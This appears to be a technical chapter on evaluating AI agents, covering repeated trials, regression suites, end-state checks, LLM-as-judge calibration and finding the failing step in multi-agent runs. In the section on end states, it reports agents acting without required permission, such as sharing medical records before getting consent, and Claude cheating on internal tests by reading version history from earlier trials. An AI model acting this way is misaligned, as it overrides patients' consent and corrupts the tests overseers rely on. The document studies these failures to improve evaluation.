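Even unlimited repetition of the 20 tasks would leave an error of about 6.5 points. If none of the tasks involves health care, for example, repeating them will not show how the system handles it. Li and colleagues' 10,140 trials of Claude Opus 5 would have a standard error of about 0.5 points if they were all independent, but the standard error calculated by task was 1.9 points.

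Testing both versions on the same tasks helps because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other, which cancels out much of the variation in difficulty. Suppose there are 50 tasks with the same spread of difficulty, and the two versions' success rates have a correlation of 0.5. Miller's formula for paired comparisons then gives a smallest reliably detectable difference of about 26 points with one trial per task and 14 with ten. If the versions differ by one small edit, the correlation may be closer to 0.9, and ten trials per task could then detect a difference of about 9 points.

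When engineers only want to know whether a system has improved on a fixed set of tasks, repeating the tasks is enough. Bjarnason and colleagues collected runs in which a coding agent's best and worst scores over ten passes through the same problems differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculated that, with typical variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 full passes per version, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a low p-value from one pass per version can't replace repeated passes, because it describes only those two passes and doesn't show how much each version varies.

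### Regression suites and tasks from real failures

Engineers use collections of tasks to measure improvement and to catch regressions. In Anthropic's terms, a capability suite contains tasks that the agent often fails, so its score has room to rise. A regression suite contains tasks that the agent already handles and should pass nearly every time, so a drop in the score suggests that a change broke something. When an agent becomes reliable at a capability task, engineers can move the task to the regression suite.

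An agent that passes each regression task nearly every time will still cause false alarms. If a suite has 50 tasks and the agent passes each one 99% of the time, at least one task will fail in about 40% of runs of the suite. Before blaming the latest change, an engineer can repeat the failed task ten times. Repetition also helps catch real regressions. If a change cuts the success rate on one task from 99% to 80%, a single trial will miss the problem 80% of the time, but ten trials will miss it only 11% of the time.

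An average score can hide a regression. If a new prompt fixes five tasks and breaks five others, the average stays the same, but some users will lose something they relied on. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks by whether the agent solves them always, sometimes or never, then applies a paired test to the tasks that the agent started or stopped always solving.

Anthropic advises developers to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, such as bug reports and support complaints. The complaint about the three missing companies could become one of these tasks. An engineer takes the user's request, lists the companies a good answer must include, and asks another expert whether the list is fair. Because the web changes, it helps to give the agents a fixed collection of pages to search. The engineer also writes a reference answer and confirms that the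 grader accepts it.

Before changing anything, the engineer should run the old version on the new task several times. People complain about the runs that went badly, and some of those runs were unlucky. If the old version succeeds 90% of the time, it will probably pass the next run without any change, so a useless edit would look like a fix.

Tasks drawn from complaints also push the system in one direction. If every task checks only that an agent searches enough, engineers may end up with one that searches for everything. To avoid this, Anthropic tested web search in Claude with both questions that need a search, such as the weather, and questions the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

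Tasks and graders can be faulty. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. An Anthropic researcher found that some tasks were ambiguous and that a grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the errors and gave the agent a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. If a strong model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is probably broken.

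### What a correct end state can hide

The main objection to end-state checks is that an agent can reach the right result in the wrong way. Yao and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that an agent could pass one of their tasks by returning an item without the customer's confirmation, which the store's policy requires.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measured how often agents break rules while reaching the required outcomes. It turned 47 real cases of people helping patients get care into simulations where an agent deals with insurers, clinics and suppliers, and needs the patient's consent before sharing medical records. If the agent shares the records first and asks afterward, the final state can look the same as if it had asked first, so the simulation checks each action when it happens. In 254 (28%) of 921 trials that reached every required outcome, the agent broke a rule,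 most often by acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its trials, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%.

Other estimates are higher but less certain. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined three models on τ-bench and classified 27 to 78% of their successes as corrupt, but it relied on GPT-5 to judge most of the violations. The share of successes with any violation can also exaggerate the danger, because some violations are minor. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked at trials with perfect end-state scores and found 449 cases in which an agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade. In 11 other cases, the agent did arithmetic itself when it should have used a calculator tool, though in the example given, 248 + 259 = 507, the answer was right. These lapses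 are much less serious than sharing medical records without consent.

Part of the problem is that graders check too little of the end state. A grader that only looks for the right booking will pass an agent that also made an extra one. Li and colleagues compare the state before and after each trial and reject extra changes as well as missing or wrong ones. *ToolSandbox* defines "minefields", events that must not happen, and scores a trial zero if one does. If a team sends emails or shares files, the environment also has to record what it sent or shared, because a sent email may not change the database.

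Such rules avoid the brittleness of tests that prescribe the agent's steps. "Get consent before sharing records" restricts only the order of two events and leaves every other choice to the agent.

Waste is simpler to measure, because testers can record the time, tokens and money each trial uses. In Vasudevan and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 cost $5.46 per case and had a strict success rate of 52.5%, which works out to about $10.40 per fully correct case. GPT-5.6 Terra cost $1.63 per case and had a rate of 46.1%, or about $3.50 per fully correct case. The difference in success rates was not statistically significant, so the cheaper model might be the better choice for many buyers.

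Repeated trials expose much of the success that is due to luck. An agent that guesses which of two accounts to credit will pass about half its trials, but it has less than one chance in a thousand of passing ten in a row. Repetition does not help when the test has the same flaw in every trial. Cao and colleagues found successes that depended on quirks of the simulated user, which could help an agent every time.

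Cheating can also raise a score. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained an unfair advantage by examining the version history left by earlier trials. The end state was correct, but the agent had not solved the problem unaided. Starting each trial in a fresh environment removes that shortcut and makes the trials independent, as the formulas for pass@k and pass^k require.

An end-state check can also fail a trial that arguably should have passed. In one task from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, a customer asked to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. The policy did let any passenger change cabin, and it let passengers in higher cabins change flights, so Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, upgraded the ticket first and then changed the flights. The expected outcome was a refusal, so the grader counted this as a failure, but Anthropic's *Introducing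 Claude Opus 4.5* describes the solution as insightful and legitimate.

Anthropic's system card for the model, a report on its testing, is more cautious. It says that the model followed the letter of the policy but reached a result the policy was meant to prevent. If the airline wants cheap tickets to be final, the agent undermined the rule, but if the airline is happy to sell an upgrade, a refusal would have been worse for everyone. The task's designers had assumed one of these preferences without stating it in the policy. When Anthropic's testers added that the policy was meant to prevent changes by any route, the behavior disappeared. Correcting this and other problems in the airline tasks raised the model's score from 70.1% to 87.8%.

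The grader could not have revealed that the policy was ambiguous, because it contained the same assumption, so someone had to read what the agent did. Anthropic does not accept a test score at face value until a person has read some of the transcripts. The sample should include successes as well as failures. If 5% of successful trials break a rule, a sample of 20 successes has a 64% chance of including at least one violation, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. Once a reader has found a violation, engineers can often write code that checks for it in every later trial, but some rules are hard to turn into code. The *BABA-Bench* cases contain 134 rules of conduct that require a judgment about the transcript, and Vasudevan and colleagues left all of them out of the grade.

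## Grading with a language model

Code can check whether a research report names a particular company, but not whether the report as a whole is good, because quite different reports could all be good. People can grade the reports, but 50 tasks with ten trials each produce 500 of them to read. Developers therefore often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades an output or transcript against written criteria. Anthropic advises using code where possible and a judge for the rest.

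For its Research system, Anthropic used five criteria. A judge can only guess at some of them unless it receives more than the report:

| Criterion | Question | What the judge needs to see |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Do the claims match the sources? | The report and the text of the sources |
| Citation accuracy | Does each cited source support its claim? | The same, with the place of each citation |
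| Completeness | Does the report cover everything the user asked for? | The request and the report |
| Source quality | Did the agents prefer primary sources to weaker secondary ones? | The sources, and ideally the search results they passed over |
| Tool efficiency | Did the agents use the right tools a reasonable number of times? | The transcripts |

### One call or several

Anthropic's engineers first tried several model judges, each grading one component. They found that a single model call, which returned scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and a pass-or-fail grade, was the most consistent and agreed best with human judgments, though they gave no figures for the agreement. It worked especially well on questions with a clear answer, such as which three drug companies have the largest research budgets.

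Anthropic's later guide suggests nearly the opposite, using a separate judge for each dimension, but it gives no figures either. The length of the material may explain the difference. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) collected 2,458 cases, each with an agent's output, one concrete criterion and a human label for whether the output meets it. The research reports averaged 7,100 tokens and the coding transcripts 49,400. Putting several criteria into one call changed accuracy on the reports only slightly, and sometimes improved it. On the transcripts, all six judges were less accurate once a call contained four or five criteria, often by ten points or more. One call is probably enough for a report of ordinary length, but tool efficiency may need a separate call because the judge has to assess it from transcripts.

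### How well a single judge does

Of the 18 models that Peng and colleagues tested as judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on the reports (94.7%) and GPT-5.4 scored highest on the transcripts (89.4%). Each score is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria that the output met and its accuracy on criteria that the output failed, so a judge that always answers yes gets 50%. Human annotators scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the transcripts against the same final labels. The best models were therefore about as accurate as a person, at least on clear questions. Peng and colleagues had removed criteria that were ambiguous or that nobody could check from the available evidence.

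Judges did far worse when they had to notice a fault that nobody had pointed out. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took transcripts and reports from research agents and had a language model plant one error in each, leaving the rest unchanged. Two people confirmed that the error was there. A judge then scored the original and the damaged version separately, and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of tool-use errors and 47.5% of errors in reports. A judge that gives both versions the same score has missed the error, but because such ties counted as failures, these rates can't be compared directly with the 50% expected from a coin flip.

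Scoring a transcript step by step, rather than all at once, raised GPT-5.4's success on reasoning errors from 37.1% to 55.7%. Scoring reports passage by passage raised it from 38.0% to 55.3%. But some faults, such as a report drifting away from the question, are easier to see in the whole document. Telling the judge exactly what to look for also helps. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), judges that received a list of subgoals for each task agreed closely with a human rater, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement). These values are somewhat inflated because they count ambiguous cases as agreement.

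Other agreement figures also depend on what the human raters did. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators saw the judge's scores and reasons and marked 97.5% of them as reasonable. People may accept a plausibly explained score that they would not have given themselves. In *VeriWeb* (2025), annotators gave their own scores to 50 answers from a research agent. Their scores correlated at 0.92 with the judge's, although the judge was stricter on middling answers. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports. An expert agreed with the judge 68% of the time but with another expert only 58%. The sample is small, but if experts disagree that often, the criteria probably need improving before the judge does.

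### Panels and judges with tools

Several judges can outvote one judge's mistake only if the others don't make it too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences, each already labeled by 100 people, and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The actual vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

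If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much information as this number of independent judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For Kohli's panel, ρ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1/ρ, or about 2.6.

More capable judges can share even more errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, and their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In a separate experiment with ten weaker judges, treating every vote as independent made a difference between two sets of responses look statistically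 significant in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper test found no significant difference.

A second judge may add more when the criteria are concrete. Peng and colleagues found that the errors of three leading judges overlapped by only 16% on reports and 21% on transcripts, though independent judges with so few errors would overlap even less. On coding transcripts, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while the others tended to be too lenient. Asking the same judge several times is cheaper and evens out random variation. However, most of the gain came within three to five votes, and no number of votes corrects an error the judge makes every time.

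A judge that only reads what it receives cannot detect some errors, such as a report attributing a figure to a web page that does not contain it. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that gather evidence by searching, running code or inspecting the environment. It also compares five judges that carry out explicit checks, some with tools, with three that only reason about the text. On one test, the best checking judge scored 83.7% and the best of the others 73.9%. On another, the best checking judge scored 66.7% and the best of the others 67.7%, while most of the checking judges did much worse. Most of the models were small, and the tests consisted of fixed pairs of answers, so the results are weak evidence of how well a judge with tools would check citations.

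An operator who has stored the pages as the agents saw them can simply give those pages to the judge.

### Measuring and correcting the judge's errors

Even a judge that is often wrong can give a useful estimate of a system's success rate if the operator knows how often it is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a method from 1978 for medical screening tests:

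1. People grade a sample of outputs as good or bad, preferably without seeing the judge's verdicts.
2. The judge grades the same sample. The share of good outputs that it passes is its sensitivity, q₁. The share of bad outputs that it fails is its specificity, q₀.
3. The judge grades all the outputs under test, which gives the observed pass rate, p.
4. The operator calculates the true share of good outputs, θ.

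The judge passes some good outputs and some bad ones, so p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 95% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones, and passes 80% of the outputs under test. The estimated share of good outputs is then (0.80 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.50 / 0.65, or about 77%. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 769 are good, and the judge passes about 731 of those and 69 of the 231 bad ones, for a total of 800.

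The correction is small here because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. If half of the outputs were good, the same judge would pass 62.5%. If 95% were good, it would pass about 92%. With these error rates, the raw score is too high when the true share of good outputs is below about 86%, and too low above that.

The two error rates are estimates. If people label 100 good and 100 bad outputs and the judge then grades 1,000, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70 to 85%. Having the judge grade a million outputs would narrow the interval only from 15 points to 13, because most of the uncertainty comes from the human labels.

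People could grade 200 randomly chosen outputs, ignore the judge and get an interval of about 12 points. Lee and colleagues also tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat direct human grading with the same number of labels. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right more than about 85% of the time for its corrected estimate to be better than direct grading. A weaker judge saves work mainly if the operator can reuse one set of labels for many later tests.

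A judge's error rates depend on its model and prompt. When Peng and colleagues told judges to count a criterion as met only if it was explicitly and completely satisfied, Qwen3.5-27B gained 11.8 points on coding transcripts, while Kimi K2.6 lost 9.2. An operator who changes the judge's model or prompt therefore has to measure its errors again, but can reuse the existing human labels. Anthropic also recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks information. A person can then grade those cases.

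### Why comparisons mislead

Reusing the error rates assumes that the judge errs at the same rates on the new system's outputs. Suppose engineers edit the lead agent's prompt, and the reports become more polished but less accurate. The judge still passes 95% of good reports, but it now passes 50% of bad ones because they are more polished.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports that are good | 77% | 70% |
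| Share of bad reports that the judge passes | 30% | 50% |
| Observed pass rate | 80% | 81.5% |
| Estimate using the old error rates | 77% | 79% |

The new version is 7 points worse, but its raw score is 1.5 points higher. The correction makes the mistake bigger, because it divides the difference between the raw scores by 0.65.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind Qwen, and another's put it 11.5 points behind. Correcting the scores with the same error rates for both models widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. None of the four confidence intervals contained the true difference. The judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones,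 but did better with Qwen's.

The remedy is to label a sample of outputs from each version. Fiedler's most dependable method, PPI++, starts with the share of good outputs in a version's labeled sample. It then adjusts that share by part of the difference between the judge's pass rate on all the outputs and its pass rate on the sample. If the judge is nearly useless, the adjustment shrinks toward zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. In the biology case, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. When a judge is that poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a better formula.

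A single version of a judge can also make different errors on different topics. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) describes a way to calibrate a judge separately for different groups of cases, but warns that the method may not protect groups missing from the labeled data.

### Order, length, style and related models

Judges respond to features unrelated to quality. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues measured several of these effects in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). When they asked GPT-4 which of two answers was better, then swapped the order and asked again, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. They also padded lists in 23 answers by repeating the same points in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model each preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. These models are old, so the figures don't estimate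 a current judge's bias, but they are a reason to test for it.

The effect of style on a judge is harder to isolate. In RM-Bench, one of the tests in You and colleagues' comparison, judges must pick the correct answer when the answers also vary in style. One judge scored 87.6% on a more general test but 64.9% on this one, and another fell from 86.0% to 73.9%. The two tests also use different questions, so style may explain only part of the drop.

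The evidence that judges favor related models is mixed. In Zheng and colleagues' study, the GPT-4 judge gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human voters did, and the Claude judge gave its own a rate about 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favor itself. The researchers concluded that they had too little data to establish a bias. In Fiedler's biology case, the Gemma 4 31B judge underrated the older Gemma model, just as an unrelated judge did. Using a judge from another company is still a sensible precaution, but it does not guarantee an independent judgment. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as strongly correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40).

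An engineer can test for some of these effects. To test for order effects, the engineer has the judge compare each pair twice, once in each order, and treats contradictory verdicts as a tie. To test for length effects, the engineer pads a few reports without adding information and checks whether their scores rise.

### The content farms

In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic's engineers describe a fault that human testers found and automated tests missed. Their early Research agents consistently chose content farms, websites that mass-produce pages to rank highly in search engines, over more authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding guidance on source quality to the agents' prompts helped.

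Anthropic does not explain why the automated tests missed this, or whether the judge's rubric already included source quality. A judge could miss it because a report that accurately repeats and correctly cites a content farm still matches its sources. The citations also don't show what the agents could have read instead. In the invented run with three missing companies, a judge given only the finished report would have no evidence of the university survey that subagent B ignored. Comparing versions would not help either if they all chose sources the same way.

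Once a person notices such a fault, engineers can add a criterion for it and give the judge the search results. A calibrated score can support a claim such as "about 77% of reports like these meet these criteria, with a margin of roughly 7 points". It is much weaker evidence about a single report. In the worked example, 9% of the reports the judge passed were bad, and 19% of those it failed were good. A score for the report, like an end-state check, cannot show whether the agents behaved acceptably while producing it.

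## Finding the step that made a run fail

A low score shows that a run failed, but not where it went wrong. Failure attribution is the task of finding the agent and the step responsible. The usual target is the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This error can occur long before the failure becomes visible.

### A wrong answer that began with a brief

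Suppose a user asks which of three drug companies spent the most on research in 2025 and gets the wrong answer. The table shows an invented trace of the run.

| Step | Agent | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lead agent | Planned to compare the companies' research spending in 2025 |
| 2 | Lead agent | Wrote three briefs. A and C were to find spending "in 2025", but B was to find it "in the latest annual report" |
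| 3 | Subagent B | Opened the first annual report it found, which covered 2024 |
| 4 | Subagent B | Returned "$6.1 billion" without a year |
| 5 | Lead agent | Put the figure in a column headed "2025" |
| 6 | Lead agent | Named A's company as the biggest spender |

B's company actually spent $8.4 billion in 2025, more than either of the others. The failure becomes visible at step 6, but step 6 follows correctly from the figures in the column. The decisive error is at step 2, because B would probably have looked for the right report if B's brief had named the year.

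Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write the definition in symbols. Let τ be the failed run, and let τ(i) be the run that would have followed if someone had corrected step i and let the agents continue. Z is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. The decisive step is then:

i* = min { i : Z(τ(i)) = 0 }

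In words, it is the first step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Here the minimum is step 2, though correcting a later step might also have saved the run. If B had reported the year at step 4, the lead agent might have noticed the problem, and a corrected answer at step 6 would have saved the run by definition.

The formula doesn't define what counts as a correction. *HPFA* (2026), a paper on errors in model reasoning, counts any replacement step that leads to success. By that definition, step 1 could be decisive too, because a plan with a warning about the year would have prevented B's error. So someone first has to judge which steps were mistakes.

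The decisive step also depends on which agent was responsible for catching the error. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) do not treat an error as decisive while another agent is still responsible for checking for it. If the lead agent's prompt requires that agent to verify the year of every figure, the decisive step by their definition is step 5. Both answers are defensible, and they lead to different repairs, one to the briefs and one to the checking.

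### Common kinds of failure

The best-known classification of such errors comes from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* They began with 150 traces, which expert annotators studied closely. The result was a list of 14 kinds of failure, and annotators who applied it agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.88. The researchers then had an LLM judge apply the list to more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks. The 14 kinds fall into three categories:

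| Category | How it appears in the drug-company run |
|---|---|
| System design issues | The lead agent writes a brief that doesn't specify the year |
| Misalignment between agents | B does not tell the lead agent which year its figure covers |
| Task verification | The lead agent does not check the figure before using it |

One failed run can contain all three kinds of fault, so the frequency of a category doesn't measure how often that kind of fault makes a run fail. The systems ran on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, and the proportions may differ for current models.

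A mistake in a failed run is weak evidence that the mistake caused the failure, because mistakes are also common in runs that succeed. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, took 1,048 of Cemri and colleagues' traces and added 780 of their own. They had a model mark local errors that did not seem to decide the outcome by themselves. The model found at least one in 75.2% of the failed runs and 54.3% of the successful ones. Failed tool calls made up 24.5% of these errors and wrong actions 23.0%. Agents corrected their own error in 20.3% of cases, and a managing agent intervened in 9.8%.

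### How well models name the agent and the step

Reading a long trace takes hours, so researchers have tried to get language models to do it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, 184 logs of failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Magentic-One, a system with a fixed lead agent, produced 58 of the logs, and CaptainAgent, which assembles a team for each task, produced the other 126.

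The simplest methods give a model the whole log at once, show it one step at a time, or ask it repeatedly which half contains the error. Liao and colleagues compare these with random guessing and with their own method, which they published in October 2026. All figures are percentages of logs:

| Method | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Agent, CaptainAgent | Step, CaptainAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
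| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole log at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| One step at a time | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| Repeated halving | 36.2 | 6.9 | 30.1 | 16.6 |
| Liao and colleagues' method | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

On the CaptainAgent logs, all three simple methods were worse than random guessing at identifying the step that caused the failure. A model that reads the whole log often identifies the right agent, but an engineer still has to search through every step that agent took. In the drug-company run, the lead agent took four of the six steps.

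Liao and colleagues' method starts at the final answer and traces backward which agent used information from which earlier step. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This produces up to four candidate steps, and a model then judges, without rerunning anything, whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. The method scored 3.45 percentage points higher than the best earlier method on the Magentic-One logs, a difference of two of the 58 logs. Some figures for the other methods come from their original papers and others from new tests, so small differences mean little.

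In *DCFA* (September 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues take a similar approach. Their method first collects all the small deviations in a log and builds a graph of which steps depended on which. It uses the graph to guess the decisive error, then examines the steps around the guess and estimates how correcting each would change the outcome. They report up to 8.27% better step accuracy on Who&When than earlier methods, across six models. Long logs are the main difficulty. According to the paper, earlier leading methods averaged around 15% step accuracy on logs of ten steps and were close to zero on logs of about 100.

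Part of the difficulty is that the Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the cases a developer could not reliably find the cause from such a log. In April 2026 they released a set of 220 failures with full traces from Magentic-One, CaptainAgent and the coding system SWE-Agent. With the full trace, their best reading method identified the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to about 54% and 17%. The full trace thus improved step accuracy by 13 percentage points, which the paper's summary reports as a relative improvement of 76%.

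These figures also assume that the model is given the correct answer to the task, which someone investigating a complaint may not have. Without it, the method found the right step in 26.1% of failures. Human annotators did not always agree on the step. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is interpreted like kappa. A method that picks a different step from the final label may therefore still have picked a reasonable one.

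Some high scores come from patterns in the labels. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67 to 96% of the time in their tests. On failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay, the rule did little better than chance. Tests with deliberately introduced faults can have a different pattern. In one such set, according to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), the agents' written reasoning stopped after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning found the error 99.7% of the time. It is worth checking how a rule this simple would score on the same data before relying on a published accuracy figure.

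### Testing a diagnosis by replay

An engineer can use replay to test a diagnosis without relying on anyone's label. The engineer restores the run to the moment before the suspected step, makes one correction and lets the agents continue. Because the continuation can differ each time, the engineer has to repeat the replay and compare the results with continuations from the same point that keep the original action.

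Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested 13 models in this way, most of them current. The models read 62 failed runs in which single agents did office work for a simulated online shop. For each run, a model chose one step and one replacement action. The researchers then let the original agent continue five times with the replacement and five times without it, and scored the diagnosis as follows:

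effect = (successes with the correction − successes with the original action) / 5

They removed free text, such as the stated reason for a refund, from the replacement action so that the diagnosing model could not use it to send the agent advice.

Grok 4.7 had the highest average effect, at 51.3 percentage points, and the lowest was 32.3. No difference between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Current models can therefore repair roughly half of such failures with one action, which is much more encouraging than the step accuracies on Who&When. But the two tests measure different things, because a repair can work at a step that no annotator would call the cause.

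In one run, an agent had to pay a customer compensation for late deliveries and confirm it by email, but the email was missing or incomplete. Seven models replaced the email at step 43. All five continuations then succeeded, compared with one of five when the original email was kept. Two models went back to step 34 and had the agent look up another order. Three continuations then succeeded, compared with none without the change. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42 from €2.66 to €12.26. All five continuations with that change failed, while three of the five without it succeeded. Nobody could have known for certain from the wording of this diagnosis that it would make the run worse.

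The starting point matters as much as the number of repetitions. When Canale and Soulis restarted the failed runs from a random step and changed nothing, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, compared with only about 4.5% from the steps that Grok 4.7 chose. The agent gets another chance to avoid its mistake only if the run restarts before that mistake. The comparison runs must therefore start from the same step as the corrected ones.

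Reading a run and replaying it can lead to very different conclusions about which errors mattered. Huang and colleagues replayed runs in which a model had marked errors that did not seem decisive. In one system that answered multiple-choice questions, 1% of the failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged, and 42% succeeded when replayed with one such error corrected. Many of those errors apparently mattered more than they seemed to. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the corrections, and a correction from a strong model may contain part of the solution that the team could not find itself. To avoid this, a correction should change only what was wrong with the step.

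### A debugging procedure

An engineer who receives several complaints about wrong company figures can start by grouping the failures, because a single failure may be bad luck but a recurring one points to a fault worth fixing. It is better to group them by what happened in the traces than by what the users saw. In the run described in the section on records, the three missing companies looked like the same failure to the user, but each was missing for a different reason.

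The next step is to compare failed and successful runs of the same task. Suppose the engineer runs the drug-company question 40 times, and the answer is wrong in 12 runs. A page failed to load in 6 of the 12 failed runs, which looks suspicious until the engineer finds the same problem in 14 of the 28 successful ones. B's brief is more informative:

| B's brief | Runs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
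| Does not name the year | 12 | 9 (75%) |
| Names the year | 28 | 3 (11%) |

This comparison doesn't prove that the brief is the cause. The lead agent might leave out the year mainly when it has misunderstood the question, and the misunderstanding might spoil the answer in some other way. To test whether the brief is the cause, the engineer restores a failed run to the moment before B starts and adds "for 2025" to B's brief. Everything else stays the same, including what A and C found. The engineer then runs B and the lead agent from that point ten times with the corrected brief and ten times with the original one.

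Suppose the answer is right in nine of the ten corrected replays and three of the ten unchanged ones. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would occur only about 2% of the time if the correction made no difference. With five replays of each kind, four right answers against one would give a p-value of about 0.21, which is too weak to show that the correction made a difference. Smaller effects need far more replays. Distinguishing a success rate of 55% from one of 45% takes about 390 of each kind, by the sample-size formula from the section on repeated trials.

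Restoring a run is easier in a simulation than on the web. Canale and Soulis re-executed every recorded action up to the chosen step and checked that each result matched the original exactly. A research team's engineer can use stored copies of the pages up to that point, but B may then send new queries that have no stored result. The corrected and unchanged replays should therefore use the same search tool over the same period, or a fixed collection of pages. If agents can send email or spend money, the replays must run in a copy of the environment where those actions have no real effect.

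A model can suggest where to start, but it may suggest a different step if asked again. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same failures twice, it chose the same step in only 74% of them. Asking several times and replaying each suggested step takes more computation, but it avoids using every replay on one bad guess. In Chen and colleagues' test, adding replay to automatic attribution raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or by about seven of the 220 failures.

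After confirming a cause, the engineer should test the repair by running the original task from the beginning and by trying other tasks in the group, because a repair that works on one run from one saved point may not work elsewhere.

### Comparing a repair with a plain rerun

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) shows how easily a useless repair can look successful. It studies four simulated settings in which each user has a separate agent and the agents share something, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a queue for merging code or a group order. In all four, teams that could exchange messages achieved less for the group than a single agent serving everyone. Unlike a lead agent's subagents, each agent in these teams represents a different person, but the same method applies to any team.

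In the group orders and bookings, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the team failed if the final order did not honor it. The agent that placed the order had been sent the request in 94 to 99% of cases, but had it in its context window in only 47 to 67%. Agents often placed orders before reading their messages.

The researchers took failed runs and tried several repairs. They also reran the same tasks with no change at all:

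| Change | Claude Opus 5: request honored | Claude Sonnet 5: request honored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent can place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No agent can place the order with unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on items and acknowledgments from their owners | 78.9% | 72.0% |

For Opus 5, giving one agent control of the order did about as well as rerunning with no change (the first row). Without that comparison, the change would seem to have fixed nearly half of the failures. If an engineer tried three useless changes, each on a different failed order, there would be an 84% chance at Opus 5's rerun rate that at least one would appear to work. By contrast, the block on unread messages beat a plain rerun by about 28 points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5.

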